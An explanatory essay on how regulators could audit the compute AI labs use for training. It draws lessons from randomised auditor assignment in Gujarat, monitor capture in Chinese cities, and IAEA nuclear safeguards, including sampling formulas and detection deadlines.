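Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have an environmental audit, but each chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that tested an alternative. In the treatment group, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid from a central fund. Independent teams also repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check their accuracy.

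Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. This looks like the Spanish bunching, except that here the false figures came from the auditors, who were supposed to prevent them. The new arrangement made auditors report more truthfully and greatly reduced the share of factories they wrongly passed as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution.

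That last result matters most for the public, because more accurate reports would have been of little use if the factories had kept polluting as much as before. It also suggests that at least some factories could afford to pollute less but previously had no reason to.

The experiment tested the reforms together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to combine them, since they support one another. Central payment stops auditors from losing money by telling the truth, but it doesn't give them a reason to work hard, as back-checks do. A government that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on the same results.

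Labs in Illinois will hire their own auditors, much as in Gujarat's old system. A version of Gujarat's reform would be easy to design. The state could approve a list of auditors, assign them by lot, and charge each lab a fixed fee. In the earlier example of twelve labs, repeating three of the audits would raise the yearly cost from $24 million to $30 million. The Gujarat results don't suggest that auditors would have to be public employees.

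Back-checks would be harder for compute than for factory emissions. A second team can return to a chimney and measure again, though the factory may have changed what it burns. A finished training run leaves only records, so labs would have to keep the original job logs, and the second team would need those logs as well as the first auditor's file.

Random assignment is weaker protection when the same few companies deal with each other repeatedly. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies Chinese cities and the firms assigned to run their air quality stations. The assignments were unrelated to a city's economy or environment, so cities hadn't picked friendly firms, but a city could still develop a relationship with its firm by buying other services from it. The paper finds that a reform affected these purchases where officials were young enough for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older.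 Air pollution figures dropped around the time a city signed such a contract with its firm.

AI auditors could face the same temptation, because a company that understands training clusters well enough to audit one could also sell the lab consulting or security testing. With only a dozen labs, an auditor can expect to deal with each of them again. A rule barring auditors from selling a lab anything else for several years before and after an audit would help, but it might leave very few qualified auditors.

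### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The IAEA also checks a small number of powerful parties, each of which could do great harm. Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the agency, which checks that none is missing. Before planning inspections, the agency decides how much missing material would matter and how soon it needs to detect the loss.

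In nuclear safeguards, the amount that matters is called a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing. Staying below them doesn't guarantee safety, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

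The agency sets shorter deadlines for detecting a loss of material that could be made into a weapon more quickly. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Even the one-month goal is a compromise, because a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in about ten days.

From the significant quantity, inspectors can calculate how many items to check. If a store holds N items, a thief has to take k of them to collect a significant quantity, and the inspectors accept a chance m of missing the theft, they need to check about

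n = N × (1 − m^(1/k))

Each missing item has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all k are left out is about (1 − n/N)^k. Setting that equal to m gives the formula. Suppose a store has 100 cans, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kilograms needs four cans, so inspectors must check 44 to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft. If each can held half a kilogram, the thief would need 16, and inspectors would have to check only 14.

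A compute regulator could plan in the same way. Suppose it decides that the smallest amount of hidden training that matters is 10^25 FLOP, and a lab has 1,000 job records, none covering more than 5 × 10^23 FLOP. To hide that much training, the lab would have to falsify at least 20 records, and 109 random checks would give a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If a single record could cover the whole 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would need 900 checks for the same chance. Limiting how much compute a record may cover would therefore greatly reduce the number of checks needed, provided that auditors can recognise a false record.

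Inspectors also keep a running balance, adding what arrived at a plant to the opening stock and subtracting what left and what remains. The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has error. A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could be out by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The largest AI labs pose the same problem, since a run above the European threshold needs only a tiny share of their chip time. At large plutonium plants the IAEA adds seals and cameras, so that it doesn't depend on the balance alone. At some plants inspectors also arrive at short notice on randomly chosen days, which leaves the operator less time to prepare than American cities have under their six-day schedule.

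The agency's method would transfer to compute better than its numbers would. Its figure for plutonium can stay the same for decades because physics determines how much a bomb needs, but a significant quantity of compute would soon be out of date because algorithms keep improving. Detection would also have to be faster, since the largest clusters can perform 10^25 FLOP in less than a day and no schedule of visits could catch such a run while it was under way. A regulator would need automatic logs, or would have to aim to find the run before the lab released the model.

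### Sites that nobody declared

For its first decades, the IAEA concentrated on nuclear material that countries had declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly inspected. Those inspections had checked the declared material as intended, but they weren't designed to look for anything else.

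The agency responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of nuclear work. The agency also compares each country's declarations with satellite images, trade data and published research.

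Such comparisons can work. In 1992 the agency's samples from North Korea didn't match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors could not force their way in. They could only report the case to the agency's governing board, which can refer a country to the United Nations Security Council.

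National regulators have more power over a lab than the IAEA has over a country, since they can fine the lab and in some places keep its model off the market. A treaty between governments would have much the same limits as the IAEA's safeguards. The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

Nuclear inspectors can also use physical evidence that compute auditors lack. Enriching uranium leaves microscopic particles that inspectors can wipe from a wall with a cloth years later. Once other work has overwritten a chip's memory, no trace of an earlier training run remains unless someone kept a log. Inspectors who found an undeclared data centre might be able to show that it was capable of training a large model, but not that it had trained one.

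None of this gives a detection probability for undeclared training runs. Danish officials could estimate evasion because they had a list of taxpayers and audited a random sample. The IAEA has no list of secret sites to sample from, and a compute regulator has no list of undeclared runs. A regulator could register large clusters and audit a random sample of those, which would at least show how often known clusters did undeclared work.
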